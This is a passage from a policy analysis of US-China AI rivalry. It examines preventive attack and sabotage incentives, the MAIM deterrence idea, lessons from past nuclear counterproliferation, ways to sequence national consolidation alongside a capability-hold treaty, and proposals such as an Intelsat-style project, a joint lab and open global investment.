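A believable capability hold would prevent the attack. Without the breakthrough, China's odds stay at 50%, and its threat to fight next year is still worth 3, or 2.7 at today's value. Adding this year's stake makes peace worth up to 3.7, which is better than attacking. China would also not attack if its losses from war exceeded 4, because attacking would then be worth less than the 1 that the United States can hand over this year.

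None of these numbers is an estimate, but they help to show how much the speed of the change matters.

| China's chance of winning next year | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (believable hold) | 3 | 3.7 |
| 45% | 3 | 3.25 |
| 40% | 3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3 | 1 |

The turning point is about 42%. If China's odds fell by the same 40 points at four points a year, it would never have a reason to attack, because a concession each year could make up for that year's loss. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war and concludes that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts of power. On this reasoning, Amodei's speed limits could remove the motive for an attack about as well as a fixed hold, provided China believed they would be kept.

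The example also depends on who makes the demands. War would hurt the United States too, and if China made the demands and could exploit this, peace would be worth up to 3.7 to China even after the breakthrough. China would then attack only if war cost each side less than about 1.6. But the country that has just built the stronger AI seems more likely to make the demands.

In Fearon's model, the commitment problem arises even though the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly, so it is harder to solve than the suspicion that a merger might cause. Even if the United States convinced China that it meant well today, China would still have to live with whatever a much stronger United States wanted later. A hold is one way for a rising country to limit its own new strength. Fearon notes that such a country may do better to accept a limit of this kind, since it can save the country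 from attack.

The dangerous period therefore runs from consolidation until a hold becomes believable. During that time, China can see the shift coming, but nothing is in place to prevent it. Scott Alexander thinks the monitoring technology for a deal would take a year or two to get ready, but in the example the breakthrough takes only one year.

### Sabotage costs less than war

A war cost of 4 is 40% of the value of everything in dispute. Open war between two nuclear powers could easily cost more than that, but sabotage may cost less. Suppose a war would cost 4.5, so that China would rather give in than attack. If its chance of winning stayed at 50%, its threat to fight would still be worth 0.5 next year, or 0.45 at today's value. Sabotage with an even chance of preventing the breakthrough would then be worth trying if it cost China less than 0.225, including the effects of any American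 retaliation. Most sabotage only causes a delay, which is worth less, but sabotage can also cost very little if the victim can't prove who did it.

Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes covert force as a third option for governments when diplomacy isn't working and war seems unwise. Israel has allegedly used it against Iran's nuclear programme since 2007, through cyberattacks, sabotage and the killing of scientists. It did not openly bomb the programme until 2025. If preventive action against an AI project followed the same pattern, neither government would announce the first action.

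### Threatened sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) tries to turn this temptation into a source of stability. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if any country made an aggressive bid to control superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) note in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the idea is modelled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

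Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy, so they believe MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China. The possible responses range from covert cyberattacks to open strikes on data centres. Each government knows the other could respond this way, so neither should dare to pursue superintelligence alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the threat alone might lead countries to police their own developers to avoid provoking anyone, which would amount to a capability hold without a treaty.

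The same reasoning leads them to oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. Such a project depends on rivals accepting permanent inferiority, or the risk of a superintelligence that nobody controls, without trying to prevent either. They think it would be too big to hide and would invite the sabotage it was supposed to outrun. This objection applies to merging in order to win, and a project that merged in order to stop would avoid it only if China could tell that stopping was the aim.

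Sabotage can deter a project only if the rival knows when to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a stable balance requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to disrupt it. A new training method may leave no trace visible by satellite, so a government might learn of a breakthrough only after the other side had begun to use it, too late for sabotage to help.

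Defenders of MAIM can reply that spies and hackers can find what satellites miss, that large projects employ too many people to stay secret for long, and that even a moderate chance of discovery might deter a government. These arguments are fair for today's companies, whose staff change jobs and whose security is uneven. They would apply less to a classified national project, as Biopreparat showed.

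It is also hard to say what would justify sabotage. A nuclear test is a definite event, while AI usually improves in steps that each look too small to be worth a crisis. One natural red line is the point where AI does most of the work of building its successor. But Amodei says AI has been doing much more of that work since about the summer of 2026, and there was no single day when a rival government could have said the United States had crossed the line.

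Nuclear deterrence was useful even though its lines were vague. American and Soviet leaders never fully spelled out what would start a war over Berlin, and the uncertainty probably made both more careful. The American and Chinese governments could also define some lines together, and their new dialogue on AI incidents is an obvious place to start. But uncertainty seems less likely to restrain a government that thinks it is about to win, which may treat it as permission to continue when a more careful government would stay well below the line.

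Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers spread their chips over many sites, some of them in allied countries, and can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere. A damaged project could resume within months. Repeated sabotage might still keep it from making much progress. Writing about Iran, Kunal Singh of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that such attacks are valuable mainly because they make the threat of further punishment believable. But each attack would give the victim another chance to improve its defences or retaliate.

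*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, since each would be holding the other back. But if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. One of the main arguments for a national project is that it would probably have better security than today's companies, but that security would also remove the rival's options short of a missile attack.

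Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips and software errors. If a government expected sabotage, its engineers might blame a rival for one of these failures, and the government might retaliate. A crisis hotline would reduce this risk, especially if engineers on both sides had agreed beforehand on what evidence to share.

All of this assumes that Chinese leaders expect a near-total loss of power if only the United States has superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes this the first premise of the theory. Leaders who thought AI would spread slowly through the economy would see little reason to risk a crisis over it. They would also see less reason to sign a hold.

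*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. But the two approaches overlap. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, relies on inspections but keeps a mutual threat to destroy computing power as a last resort. Such a threat seems more useful when it backs an agreement that defines a breach and sends inspectors to look for one than when it stands alone and leaves each government guessing.

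### RAND's work on preventive attack

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, has studied how likely a preventive attack would be. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They found that an attack was more likely if its aim was to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if its aim was to prevent one. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

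Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four things on which the RAND study says the risk depends:

- how large, fast and lasting the expected shift in power is
- how well the various kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, including conflict over excessive demands it might make once it is stronger

These closely fit the worked example. The first is the fall from 50% to 10%, the third is the cost of war, and the last covers the demands China would have to accept next year.

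The finding about monopolies suggests that the country ahead might attack the one behind, whereas most people who discuss a national project imagine the reverse. Before AGI exists, the country behind can't be sure that the leader will succeed, or that success will be decisive. Once one country has AGI, it knows what its rival is about to get, and it may also have new weapons that make an attack easier. So an American project that reached AGI first might be more likely to attack a Chinese project than to be attacked by it. Leaders in either country who expected the winner to attack would have another reason to fear a merger in the other.

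In the study, the odds of an attack are highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, though he doesn't suggest withholding that information.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a hold, because leaders who thought AI was an ordinary technology would not agree to one. As with the trust dilemma, much depends on whether leaders expect the winner to keep control of superintelligence. Warnings about AI's power that leave out the difficulty of controlling it could encourage an attack more than an agreement.

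One of the study's remedies is to make attacks harder by spreading computing over many protected data centres, so that no single site is vital. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, base a whole strategy on resilience. They want the United States to be able to survive strategic shocks on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, rather than to win the race or restrict it. Such resilience would make a sudden breakthrough abroad less frightening, and so weaken the motive for preventive action, without requiring an agreement. It would not address the loss of control that a hold is meant to prevent.

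### What countries did about nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision about rivals' nuclear programs since the 1940s. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, count 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, find only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

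Governments considered many more attacks than they carried out, so counting only the attacks that happened would understate how often they were tempted. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes Egyptian plans against Israel in 1967, Indian plans against Pakistan in the 1980s and American plans against North Korea in 1994. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute.

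To find out what makes an attack more likely, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compared the cases between 1941 and 2000 statistically. They found that three things make a government more likely to attack or seriously consider it:

- The two countries have fought before.
- The country with the programme is highly autocratic.
- The two countries' foreign policies conflict.

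The prospect of retaliation did not seem to deter attackers, and neither did the prospect of international condemnation.

The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their foreign policies often conflict. The finding about autocracies suggests that a Chinese national project would alarm Americans more than an American one would alarm the Chinese. Fuhrmann explains that finding by the checks that legislatures and courts place on democratic leaders. An American project that reported only to the president would face fewer of those checks, so it might alarm the Chinese more.

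The finding about retaliation is less worrying for a race between the United States and China, because the statistics cover attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons and both of these countries have them. Fuhrmann's case histories also show that fear of retaliation can deter an attack. He thinks American officials held back from bombing North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences.

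### China's bomb in 1963 and 1964

The American debate about China's first bomb is the case most like the present one, because a great power was considering an attack on another large country that was about to become much stronger. President Kennedy was deeply worried. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using saboteurs from Taiwan and attacking with tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

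In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson and his main advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

This fits the commitment problem well. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few Chinese ones would not have moved its odds from 50% to 10%. American officials weighed that small shift against the serious consequences of preventive action, and waited. They might have decided differently if they had believed China was about to get a weapon that would cancel out the American arsenal. A government that believed the strongest claims about superintelligence would be in that position.

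Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev also suggests that a deal between two countries might not let them stop a third country's project. The United States and the Soviet Union both disliked China's nuclear programme but couldn't agree to act against it together.

The Soviet Union later considered striking Chinese nuclear sites itself, during the border fighting of 1969. By then China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. Soviet officials let the threat become known, and China, which had been refusing talks, agreed to negotiate that autumn. The threat may have helped bring about the talks, but it could also have started a war, and Chinese leaders took it seriously enough to prepare for one.

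### Osirak and Iran

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that France, which had supplied the reactor, then refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme further. Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude that the peacetime strikes they studied delayed the targeted programmes, but only modestly.

The raid also led Saddam Hussein to put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme that didn't depend on a single reactor. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear plants in 1991, some survived because American officials didn't know where they were or even that they existed. The same reaction would badly damage a hold. Inspectors can check a few declared data centres, but a government that had just lost one to an attack would have a strong reason to hide the next.

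Iran had learned from Iraq and spread its nuclear programme over several sites, some of them deep underground. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps therefore judged an attack less likely than press coverage implied. They also noted that Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries then exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile bases and scientists, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Dispersal did not prevent the attack, though the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* calls it extraordinarily challenging compared with the earlier raids in Iraq and Syria.

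It is unclear whether the strikes worked. Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) warned that many in Tehran would now urge a greater effort to build a bomb, because the attack had exposed how weak Iran's conventional defences were. Within weeks Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. Further strikes followed in 2026, so any delay the first ones caused had not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

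Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its case is weak evidence about whether anyone would bomb an American or Chinese data centre. It is better evidence about what happens after an attack. The victim survives with most of its knowledge, trusts promises less and lets fewer inspectors in. Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the strikes that delayed a nuclear programme came well before the threat was imminent, when they were hardest to justify under international law. This pattern would be worrying for AI, because an attacker who learned from it would move early, perhaps when a rival had announced a merger but not yet built anything with it.

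### Attacking the wrong target

In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself and everyone can see it coming. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, treats the shift as a government's choice, such as starting a weapons programme. If the rival could see that decision at once and credibly threaten to attack, the government would not start the programme, and there would be no war. Preventive war becomes likely when the rival can't see the decision clearly, because some governments then start programmes in secret and some rivals attack on suspicion.

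Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* plainly explains the argument. The obvious example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched partly over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

The earlier numbers show how easily this could happen during a hold. Suppose the United States has agreed to one, but China thinks there is a chance u that the national project is secretly continuing towards the breakthrough. Peace is worth up to 3.7 if the United States is honest and at most 1 if it isn't, while attacking is worth 3. China prefers to attack when

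3.7(1 − u) + u < 3

which means when u is above about 26%. At 30%, it would attack a project that was probably keeping its promise.

In the earlier calculation about signals, admitting inspectors cut the officials' suspicion from 73% to 28%. With these figures, that is still slightly too high to prevent an attack, but a second round of clean inspections would bring it well below the threshold. The calculation assumes a war cost of 2. If the cost were above 4, an attack would not be worthwhile at any level of suspicion. Nothing comparable rules out sabotage, so false suspicion is more likely to cause sabotage than war.

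Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that inspection does more than catch cheats. A government that is keeping its word should want inspectors because their reports protect it from attack. The possibility of conflict can also make a deal easier. *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), a theory of deals to stop nuclear programmes, finds that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would follow without one. If nobody would act against the programme, the country building it has no reason to give it up.

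### Whether a merged project is an easier target

The nuclear cases suggest that concentrating a project at a few sites makes an attack more likely. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one vital facility when Israel attacked, so a single raid could set the whole programme back. If an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any one site and must disable them all, its chance of success is 80% against one site, 41% against four and 17% against eight.

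A merger need not reduce the number of sites, but moving all large training runs to a few declared buildings would make it easier for an attacker to find and hit them all, even though it would help inspectors. It would also conflict with RAND's advice to disperse data centres. A government could move only the largest runs and keep its reserve of permitted chips dispersed, so that an attack would interrupt training without destroying the country's computing power. Inspectors would have to monitor the dispersed chips too, but they would need to do that anyway to prevent secret training.

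Having several separate companies gives the United States some protection against sabotage. If the leading American company is two months ahead of the second, sabotaging it sets the country back by only two months. To cause a longer delay, China would have to sabotage several companies at about the same time, which would be harder to do and much harder to deny. After a merger, sabotage that delayed the project by six months could set the whole country back six months. China would therefore have more to gain from sabotage, even if the project had better security than any of the companies.

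On the other hand, an attack on a government project is more clearly an attack on the state than an attack on a private company is. When North Korean hackers damaged Sony Pictures in 2014, President Obama called it "cyber-vandalism" and responded with sanctions. He would probably have reacted more strongly if they had damaged a nuclear weapons laboratory. A merger could therefore deter some sabotage by raising the expected punishment, but it would do less to deter attacks that the victim can't trace, which are the most tempting kind.

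Whether competing companies provoke a rival less than a national project does depends on what the rival expects to happen to the companies' inventions. Because the companies sell their products abroad and publish some of their research, a foreign government might expect their advances to spread before the American military could use them to gain a decisive advantage. In the example, the fall from 50% to 10% would then be slower and smaller, perhaps small enough for peace to be the better choice. But if Chinese leaders expected the United States to seize the first company to reach a breakthrough, they would have nearly as much to fear from private companies as from a national project.

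The protection might not outlast the first attack either. IAPS points out that many independent companies now make the important American decisions about AI, but that the government would probably take a more active role if China began sabotaging them. Officials would want to control security at every developer, and might decide that one protected project was easier to defend than several. Sabotage meant to stop American AI could then push the United States into the merger China had feared. It could also leave the American public angry at China and with little interest in a hold.

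## Consolidating before, alongside or after an agreement

A merger is most dangerous before a hold becomes believable, so the order could matter a lot. Washington and Beijing could each merge their own developers and then negotiate, sign an agreement first and merge afterwards, or do both in stages.

### Merging first

Suppose the United States merges its frontier developers in January and opens talks with China in July. For six months, Chinese officials watch America's best engineers and most of its AI chips come together in one project, with no limit on what it may train and no inspectors inside.

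The appeal of consolidating first is a stronger bargaining position. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". An American negotiator who believed this would want to be as far ahead as possible before offering China anything, but a Chinese official who believed it would see the merger as an emergency and might act before July.

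A stronger country also tends to ask for more, so a newly merged American project would tempt the United States to demand a deal that preserves a decisive American advantage. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a deal would look to Beijing less like arms control than "technologically enforced containment".

Neither government has promised anything before July, so either can walk away without penalty. The United States has more reason to, because it has just improved its chances of winning. China could also walk away and merge its own developers. This order therefore depends almost entirely on premise 6, that consolidating does not destroy the other side's willingness to agree. It also requires the American government to remain willing to agree after the merger, which premise 6 doesn't cover.

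### Agreeing first

If the governments sign a hold while their companies are still separate, China sees a limit and inspectors before it sees the American companies merge. The treaty could require each country to merge its own companies. A government that secretly meant to race would then have to merge them too, so China would learn almost nothing about American motives from the merger. In the earlier example, Chinese suspicion would stay at 50% instead of rising to 73%.

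But the merger could then only help the two governments keep an agreement, since they would already have reached it. Each government would also have to control several separate companies from the first day of the hold, so the plan would depend on a harder version of premise 5. A government that can control its companies has little reason to merge them, and if it can't, the hold may fail before the merger is finished.

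In a plausible middle case, companies would obey an emergency order for a year but start looking for ways around it by the third year, so a merger in the second would make sense. Congress could prepare for this by passing a merger law that takes effect only when China passes a similar one.

Either government could leave after signing. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or disable them permanently. Even after it leaves, other members may use sabotage or force against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

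These terms would discourage a government that wanted to leave because the hold was expensive. They would do less to deter one that wanted to race, since it would be unlikely to spend its last year in the treaty destroying the chips it needed. The MIRI draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It therefore mentions stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

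Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, has a similar rule. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal collapses, the computing power each side has built since signing is destroyed, possibly through switches its rival controls. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power when it signs and adds 100 a year. A collapse after one year would destroy half of what it has, and a collapse after four years would destroy 80%.

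Each year, a government would therefore lose more by leaving, which should make the deal more stable once it has started. But governments can foresee this, which adds to the reluctance to sign that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts.

### Matching each step

The two countries could instead limit what either can lose at any one time. The MIRI draft describes a hypothetical path of this kind but does not recommend it. The path starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. The countries then tell each other confidentially where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs. Next, they negotiate limits and test ways to monitor them before the full agreement takes effect.

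No companies merge on that path. A version that ends in a merger could have four steps. In this example, the United States is six months ahead and has 100 large computing sites to China's 20.

| Step that both countries begin | What the US has lost if China stops | What China has lost if the US stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare large computing sites | The secrecy of its less visible sites | The same, and any secrecy about smuggled chips |
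| 2. Exchange inspectors | What Chinese inspectors learned about its hardware and security | What American inspectors learned about its hardware and security |
| 3. Cap training | Up to six months of lead | Very little, if it was still below the cap |
| 4. Merge developers | Competition between its companies, and any staff who quit | The same, and some of its companies' independence from the state |

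**Declaring sites** gives away little, because satellites can already see most of the largest ones. China may give away more than the United States, since an honest list would show how many restricted chips it has obtained and how badly it needs more. The declarations also provide an easy test of honesty. If China lists 20 sites and American satellites have found 23, the United States can ask about the other three before it admits any inspectors. A government that wants this step to work later should avoid building secret data centres now.

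**Exchanging inspectors** requires little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if the host country let them in. Each country could open a few sites a month, so that neither got more than one month of visits ahead of the other.

The two countries would still have to agree on what counts as equal. If each opened two sites a month, China would have opened all of its sites after ten months and the United States only a fifth. If they opened equal shares, the United States would have to open five sites for every one in China. Equal shares seem fairer for checking a cap, because what matters is how much computing power stays hidden, but the American military would probably object.

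Inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. Under the MIRI draft, a country must admit a special inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the treaty's governing council must approve each one by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would do better to allow each other a fixed number of inspections without a vote.

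**Capping training** makes the losses unequal. If both countries have the same ceiling, set at the present American level, China can keep training until it reaches that level. At its old pace, it would close half the gap in three months and all of it in six. If China then left the agreement, the United States would have lost its entire lead, though it would keep six months of alignment research.

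Separate ceilings would preserve the American lead, but Friedman expects Beijing to reject them as containment. Friedman thinks the terms most attractive to China, such as time to catch up and access to American algorithms, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Inspections can't settle that dispute because it is about what the rules should be.

A gradual approach might reduce it. China's ceiling could rise to the American one over two years, with each increase depending on clean inspections. If the deal collapsed after six months, the United States would have lost about six weeks of its lead. China would have to accept second place for a time, but it would know when that was due to end.

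Merging the companies belongs last because it is the hardest step to undo. A government can restart a training run in a day, but it can't easily rebuild four competing companies from one. By this point inspectors would have been checking separate companies for months, and if they had found no cheating, the governments could reasonably skip the merger. If one country merged its companies and the other then refused, the second would face a stronger rival, so it too would have something to lose by stopping.

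This sequence tests premise 6 in several small steps instead of one large one. Premise 5 still matters at every step, because both governments must be able to give similar orders at about the same time. Asia Society doubts that either government has an institution ready to do this for frontier AI.

The main drawback is time, because the first two steps don't slow AI at all. If they took two years and AI was 18 months from a dangerous level, the cap would begin six months too late. Third parties are also catching up, and the MIRI draft estimates that without worldwide enforcement, a deal between the United States and China would fail when the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Other countries would therefore need to join at about the time the cap begins.

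The 2026 talks have not reached the first step, but several American groups want to use them to prepare. The Center for American Progress suggests an emergency line and a shared definition of the threats that would justify slowing down. IFP, a think tank, wants the two governments to develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and prepare for verification. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

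Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects less from bargaining. It argues that each country can reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and that the most important decisions will be domestic. This is convincing for measures such as protecting model weights, which help a country even if its rival does nothing, but much less so for a cap, because a country that stops alone gives up its lead without removing the danger.

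### MacAskill's international project

Some proposals would replace the two national projects with a single project shared by several countries. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill models such a project on Intelsat, an organisation through which many governments built a satellite network. He describes the design as a work in progress and supports it only tentatively.

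The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would ban other frontier training on their territory. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. The founders would split the encrypted model weights among themselves, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

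Those measures protect the other founders from the United States. China, which could join later but would not be a founder, would get weaker protection. Any country that stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why outsiders need such reassurance. A project that reached superintelligence first might become a world government in practice, and countries that feared this might steal its model weights or attack it.

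The voting rules give China little reason to trust the promise. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The other founders would have 15% of the votes, giving the founders a combined 67%, just enough to meet the voting threshold. Even if China bought every remaining share on offer, it could not block anything the founders agreed on.

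The promise also has the commitment problem Fearon described, because nobody could enforce it against a project with superintelligence. MacAskill lists racing or conflict as a possible result of leaving China out. He presumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, so the most obvious remedy, a Chinese kill switch, is probably unavailable.

The project would advance capabilities rather than hold them, by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt and eventually building superintelligence. MacAskill wants a larger lead partly so that the project can pause for a few months at critical moments. To China, this would look like the American side merging before an agreement, with eight more countries joining it.

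Intelsat is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded to it by building a rival network, Intersputnik, as Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025).

### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose including China from the start by merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one they call "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it. OpenSeek would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one.

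Copying a model costs almost nothing, so both countries can have the best one. If they always do, each is reassured that the other can't use a better model to dominate it. A simple promise to share would not be believable, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory solves this problem as long as it remains the best in the world.

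They also want the countries to split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. If the United States had five times as much of this computing power as China, it would have to give up 40% of its share to make the split equal. That would sharply reverse current US policy, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Many of these chips could also be used to train a secret Chinese model.

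Secret projects therefore become a problem again. Each country's researchers would learn everything the laboratory knew, and could use it at home to build something slightly better. Bostrom objects that a broader international laboratory would be very hard to protect from spies, and that it would not remove the incentive to run a national project as well. He thinks it would need a binding agreement that all capable countries give up national projects. That agreement would require much the same inspectors as a capability hold.

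The joint laboratory makes more sense as part of a hold than as a substitute for one. Goldstein and Salib reject AI disarmament because it would sacrifice enormous civilian benefits, and they want the frontier to keep moving. But if both countries had agreed on a ceiling, a joint laboratory could do alignment research at that level without outrunning every secret competitor. Researchers from each country would also work alongside the other's and might notice if something was wrong.

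### Foreign shareholders

Bostrom's own proposal is open global investment, in which one or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares. It does not require a joint laboratory. A rival government might own up to about 20%. Shareholders would receive profits and votes, and the American government would promise not to seize the companies or tax away their gains.

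The hope is that Chinese leaders and investors who owned part of an American project would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom prefers company law to a new international body because courts and investors already understand it and an arrangement based on it could start much sooner than a treaty.

How much owning shares in the project would reassure China depends on whether it wants money or security. Suppose the project is worth 100, China owns 20% and Americans own the rest. If China cares as much about the gap between its gain and the Americans' as about its own gain (w = 1 in Grieco's formula), the project is worth 20 − 60 = −40 to China. That is much better than the −100 it would be worth without any shares, but China would still prefer that nobody built it, which would be worth 0.

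Bostrom concedes most of this point. He says shareholding would certainly not be enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. The United States could refuse to export its best AI no matter how many shares China owned.

China might also doubt that it would keep the shares. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* records the objection that even the American government may be unable to credibly promise to respect investors' property. Bostrom replies that demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the government's financial commitments. That is reasonable evidence about ordinary debts, but a government might treat control of superintelligence very differently.

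He suggests a technical safeguard in which each of M countries would hold a digital key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres. The data centres would keep running only while at least N messages arrived. With nine countries and N set at four, any six could shut the data centres down by staying silent. For China to be able to do this by itself, N would have to be nine, which would give each of the other eight countries the same power. With a lower N, China would have to persuade other countries to stay silent too, and many of them might be American allies.

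Open global investment could also make a hold harder to reach. Shareholders would lose money if the companies stopped improving their models, and Bostrom wants influential people in many countries to own shares so that they will resist government interference. When critics objected that his proposal does not build towards a pause, he replied that pausing would fit better in a different one.
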